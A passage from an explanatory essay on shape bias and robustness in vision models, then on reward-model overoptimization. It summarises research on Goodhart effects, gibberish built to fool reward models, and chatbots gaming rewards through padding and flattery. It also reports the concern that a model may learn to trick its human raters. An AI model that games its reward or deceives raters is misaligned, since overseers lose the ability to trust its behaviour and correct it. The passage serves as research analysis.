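It isn't clear how much of the rise in shape bias came from size. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* found no relation between its models' shape bias and their number of parameters, and a tiny transformer had a slightly higher shape bias than the convolutional network, with about a fifth of the parameters. Training matters too. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), networks that learned from images and captions had a shape bias 7% and 12% higher than similar networks that learned from labels. Wei Dai suspected that researchers had been aiming at the measure while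 scaling up their models. Another commenter replied that people had predicted the effect of scale long before anyone could afford to test it.

Shape bias can also rise because a network gets worse at recognising textures, even if it gets no better at recognising shapes. Suppose a network matches the shape in 40% of the pictures and the texture in 20%, which gives a shape bias of 67%. If it still matches the shape in 40% but the texture in only 10%, its shape bias rises to 80%. *FlexiViT* reports that networks with larger patches had a higher shape bias mainly because they were worse at textures.

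Even a shape bias of 96% wouldn't show that a network had no squiggles. The commenter who defended scale expected adversarial examples to remain but look less strange to people. He thought that networks make mistakes more like people's as they grow, but that neither networks nor people do well far from familiar inputs. He thought people cope with unfamiliar situations by experimenting, talking and passing on what they learn, and that their eyes alone would do no better than a network. Wei Dai still worried that if the first very powerful AIs learn slightly wrong values, it may not help much that a larger model would have learned the right ones ten years later.

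### Larger language models

For language models, the evidence about scale is mostly indirect, and it doesn't suggest that the gap closes as models grow. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-70B solved more of the gibberish arithmetic problems than the average for the five models tested. In Batorski and colleagues' experiments, gibberish system prompts helped a 27-billion-parameter model but not the two smallest models.

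The arithmetic result could be a matter of skill, since those strings kept most of the original words and a more capable model can understand more heavily garbled text. Skill is a weaker explanation for the system prompt result, because those prompts contained almost nothing to read. If robustness means treating meaningless text as meaningless, the larger model was less robust to these prompts. However, the models compared came from different families and differed in training as well as size.

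The experiments on readable prompts can't settle whether scale removes the gap either, because none of them used a model with more than 12 billion parameters. A direct test would be to run the same search for the same number of steps on several sizes of one model, and then ask people whether the strongest prompts for each size are real cases of the concept.

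## What happens when a learned score of human preferences is pushed to its maximum

Most of the searches described so far increased the probability of a word or the activity of some part of a model. A search can also increase the score from a reward model, which rates how good an answer is. To build one, developers show people pairs of answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and train a model to give the preferred answer a higher score. They then train a chatbot to write answers that score highly, so building a chatbot ordinarily includes a search against a learned measure of what people prefer.

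Only differences between scores matter. In the usual design, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance that a person would prefer A, and a lead of five points means 99.3%.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Suppose that an answer's score is its true value plus an error, that the two are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer that scores u then has an expected true value of u/2, because the true value and the error contribute equally to the score on average. If their variances differ, the true value's share is its variance divided by the sum of both, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A high score therefore overstates the true value on average, but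 raising the score further still raises the expected true value.

This changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve. In the last column below, true value still follows a bell curve, but the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, where the chance of an error above x shrinks only in proportion to 1/x³.

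| Score | Expected true value, bell-curve error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

About one answer in 10^23 has a true value above 10, but about one in 940 has a heavy-tailed error above 10. An answer that scores 10 is therefore almost certainly an ordinary answer with a large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for a whole family of curves. Their theorem needs these conditions:

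- The true value and the error are independent.
- The true value has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential. If two such errors add up to something enormous, one of them is nearly always responsible for almost all of it.
- Extreme true values are much rarer than extreme errors. For some p > 1, t^p × P(value > t) / P(error > t) shrinks to zero as t grows.

Then the expected true value of outcomes that score at least t falls back to the average of all outcomes as t grows, so an extremely selective search does no better or worse than picking at random. If instead the error is independent of the true value, its tail is thin enough that P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) shrinks to zero, and the true value has a finite average but no upper limit, the expected true value of the selected outcomes grows without limit as t grows.

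So it matters which kind of error real reward models have. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two open reward models, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. This suggests that the errors have thin tails too, although a search could still find extremes that sampling misses. Independence is the less plausible assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it.

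### A rise and then a fall

If the error in the score were independent of the true value and followed a bell curve, the true value would always rise with the score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true value rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. They treated its score as the true value of an answer. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized answers against the smaller models in two ways, by generating n answers and keeping the one the smaller model scored highest, and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a chatbot step by step to make high-scoring answers more likely.

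They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the optimization had moved a model from its starting point. Here it compares the probabilities that the optimized model and the starting model give to the optimized model's answers. *Prompts have evil twins* used the same measure to compare a pair of prompts.

With d as the square root of KL, and α and β as numbers that depend on the reward model, the true score followed these curves:

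best of n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

In the formula for best of n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, while the smaller model's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

Larger reward models held up better, as β fell smoothly with their size. More training data generally helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance. The chatbot's size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter chatbot gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance.

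The experiment leaves out one source of error, the gap between what raters choose and what they really want. The models, from the GPT-3 family, were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models that can. Still, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a chatbot on people's preferences without a separate reward model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the original work did not identify a comparable law for the amount of preference data.

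Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so long after extra length stops helping.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value depend on each other, and they give an example where this makes high scores misleading even though neither has a heavy tail. True value follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Answers with a true value between −1 and 1 have an error with standard deviation 2, and all other answers have no error. About one answer in 27,000 then has a true value in that range but scores 8 or more, whereas fewer than one in 10^15 has a true value of 8 or more. However high the score, the expected true value of the top answers never gets much above 1. Something similar could happen if people's comparisons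 train a reward model to score clear cases accurately but leave its scores for other cases unreliable.

### The best one-word answer

These experiments measure how much value a search loses, but they don't show what the highest-scoring answers look like. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found out in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* by having reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3, including code fragments, emoji and pieces of words from many languages.

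They tested ten open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench, a public ranking. Two from the same developer gave these results:

| Reward model | Among the highest scores | Among the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, built on Gemma 2 | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder", "HOPE" | words for rape and murder, slurs, "Hitler" |
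| 3 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.2 | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination" | code fragments such as ".assertFalse", "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

("Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.)

This search covered every possible one-token answer, and for these models the highest-scoring answers were words that most people would accept. The maximum of a learned score is therefore not always gibberish. But there are far more longer answers than the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the result may not hold for them.

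Several reward models also made errors at the low end of the scale, giving very low scores to words for minorities, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues think that these words probably appear in the training data mostly in answers that raters rejected, so the models learned to mark down the words themselves. A search for gibberish would miss this error, which could affect far more users than high-scoring gibberish.

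To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Kendall's τ averaged 0.29 between a model and the website's users, which means they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way, where chance would give 50%. It averaged 0.55 between two models, or about 78% of pairs.

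Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first. One ranked "Sports bra" first, and another chose the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The users' favourite was "Universe", which the models ranked about 320th on average. The models ranked "Black people" about 6,600th out of more than 7,000 items, while the users ranked it about 200th.

People who vote on such a website may not be typical, and they saw pictures that the models weren't given. A different group of people would also produce a different ranking. But the disagreement between models is harder to excuse, because all ten were meant to learn roughly the same thing, and they can't all be right about the greatest thing ever.

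Christian and colleagues also searched for longer answers to "What is the best thing ever?" using the 2-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring result included "authentic Love", "imperfections beautiful" and "Cheers friend!" Another included "congratulations ENJOY dearly". When the question was about the worst thing ever, one result ended "This famous response WINS!" These answers are ungrammatical, but people can tell what they are about, and they read like an exaggerated attempt to please. Strings of code fragments scored lowest for both questions. The researchers had limited computing power, so better searches might have found stranger answers.

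### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger search in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They trained a language model to get higher scores from one of two reward models, in a set-up that turned everything it wrote into nonsense. One of the reward models, built on Llama, had ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The researchers collected eight answers to each of 100 questions and requests, and compared them with answers by GPT-5 and with strings of random tokens.

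| Answers | Average score, Llama-based model | Average score, Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Gibberish, first version of the search | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Gibberish, second version of the search | 43.8 | 14.8 |

Between 92.9% and 100% of the gibberish answers scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The gibberish reply, which repeated programming terms such as "Concat" among scraps of several languages, scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. On average, the gibberish scored 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Under the usual interpretation of these scores, that gap means that only about four people in a trillion would prefer GPT-5's answer.

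The reward models rated these answers highly, but no person who saw them would agree. The argument from extensions depends on cases like this, which earlier experiments with text didn't provide.

Random tokens score low, so the model has generally learned that gibberish is bad. The exceptions are rare strings that only a search is likely to find, and their high scores can be fragile. In one version of the search, the full 2,048-token answers averaged more than 30 points, but when cut off after 1,792 tokens they averaged about 7, well below GPT-5. The high scores therefore look more like a narrow spike than a broad region of wrongly approved text.

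Whether training can remove the spikes is less clear. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a search for answers that one reward model scores highly while a second disagrees. Such disagreement often means that the answers are unlike anything in the training data. The researchers added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

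That is encouraging, but their search produced natural language, so it may never have come near the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found a year later. The repaired Go programs also resisted the attacks they had trained on, then lost to new ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest training reward models on the gibberish they found as future work. A fair test of such a model would need a new search of a different kind.

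### Padding, flattery and the limit on distance

Most reported failures from training against reward models involve readable text. Zhang and colleagues review earlier studies in which reward models favoured answers that were too long, agreed with the user too readily, or only looked correct. Gao and colleagues saw optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. In methods without a separate reward model, smaller models relied more on length, and correcting for length did not stop the true score from falling.

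A likely reason why gibberish is missing from this list is that developers usually penalize distance from the starting model. They train the chatbot to maximize

average score − λ × KL

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

P(answer | starting model) × e^(score / λ)

This resembles the formula for faces, in which a judge's verdict counts only alongside how likely the picture was to begin with.

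This protection can be strong. The best string Kwa and colleagues found by searching had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the starting model. Suppose a string this unlikely scored 26 points more than ordinary answers. With λ = 1, its share of the trained model's answers would be about e^(26 − 1,340), which is effectively zero. It would become common only if λ fell below about 0.02, but then it would quickly replace nearly all other answers. (Repetitive gibberish would need a smaller drop in λ, because language models can predict repetition easily.) Even with a low λ, training could reward the string only if the chatbot happened to write it or something similar.

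Zhang and colleagues switched the penalty off, and their set-up produced nonsense from the start. Their result shows that high-scoring gibberish exists and that a purpose-built search can reach it. Neither this result nor the other experiments show whether the training behind today's chatbots ever reaches it.

The penalty does much less to prevent padding and flattery, because the starting model already writes long and flattering answers fairly often, and making them somewhat more common moves the model only a little from where it started. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever the penalty. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

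A limit on distance could also fail completely if scores had a heavy tail. Suppose the starting model's scores followed the heavy-tailed curve used in the table above. A trained model could then give an answer scoring above 1,000 in one of every 1,000 replies and otherwise behave as before. That would raise its average score by about 1.5 at a KL of about 0.013. If scores followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the same rise would require a KL of about 1.1. Kwa and colleagues also show that when the error is heavy-tailed, some models get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no more useful than it.

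Their measurements suggest that current reward models aren't like this. Using their best string in 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. For comparison, picking the best of 60,000 answers has a KL divergence of about 10.

Developers can also collect fresh judgments from people during training and build a new reward model from them. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that a chatbot covering the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, will have a true score β × d × log k higher than with a single round. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round, and they expect the formula to break down when the rounds get very short. Fresh judgments should help with errors that appear only far from the training data, and raters would easily reject gibberish. New judgments help less when the raters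 themselves like the flattery. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* adds that a model may exploit its reward model faster than people can correct it, or may learn to trick them.

### From answers to states of the world

A high score for an answer means that a rater would probably like reading it, not that its consequences would be good. An unusually high score for a string of code fragments is therefore weak evidence about a system that judges accurate descriptions of outcomes. The comparison with EloEverything is the most relevant evidence because the models ranked things in the world, such as sex, technology and groups of people. They misjudged familiar things, and a planner that used such a score would act on those mistakes even without unusual input.

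The tail calculation may also apply to rewards based on real outcomes, but with different distributions. Kwa and colleagues point out that heavy tails are common in the real world, for example in financial returns, so these rewards are more likely to have them than a score for text. Developers could cap the reward so that no single error has a large effect. But true value can also have a heavy tail, and a cap would hide real differences at the extremes. For example, a trading program with a capped reward would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a loss that just reached the cap.

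Even an error that is neither random nor bizarre can cause trouble when a search covers all possible outcomes. Grace doubted that giving satisfaction slightly more weight than joy would be a disaster. Suppose a life has ten units to divide between joy and satisfaction, its true value is √(joy × satisfaction), and a model trained on familiar lives has learned the score 0.49 × joy + 0.51 × satisfaction.

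| Joy | Satisfaction | True value | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4.90 | 4.98 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.90 | 5.02 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 5.10 |

In familiar lives the learned score is off by 0.12 at most, and it always rises when a life gets more of either good, but an optimizer that maximizes it will choose a life without any joy. This happens mainly because the score is a straight weighted sum, not because its weights are slightly wrong. With the same weights in the form joy^0.49 × satisfaction^0.51, the optimizer would choose 4.9 units of joy and 5.1 of satisfaction, and people would lose almost nothing. Grace is right if training finds this curved version, but the familiar lives in the table give training little basis for choosing it over the straight one. A rater who saw a joyless life would object at once, so developers could correct this error by asking raters about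 extreme cases, provided that people could picture those cases well enough to judge them.
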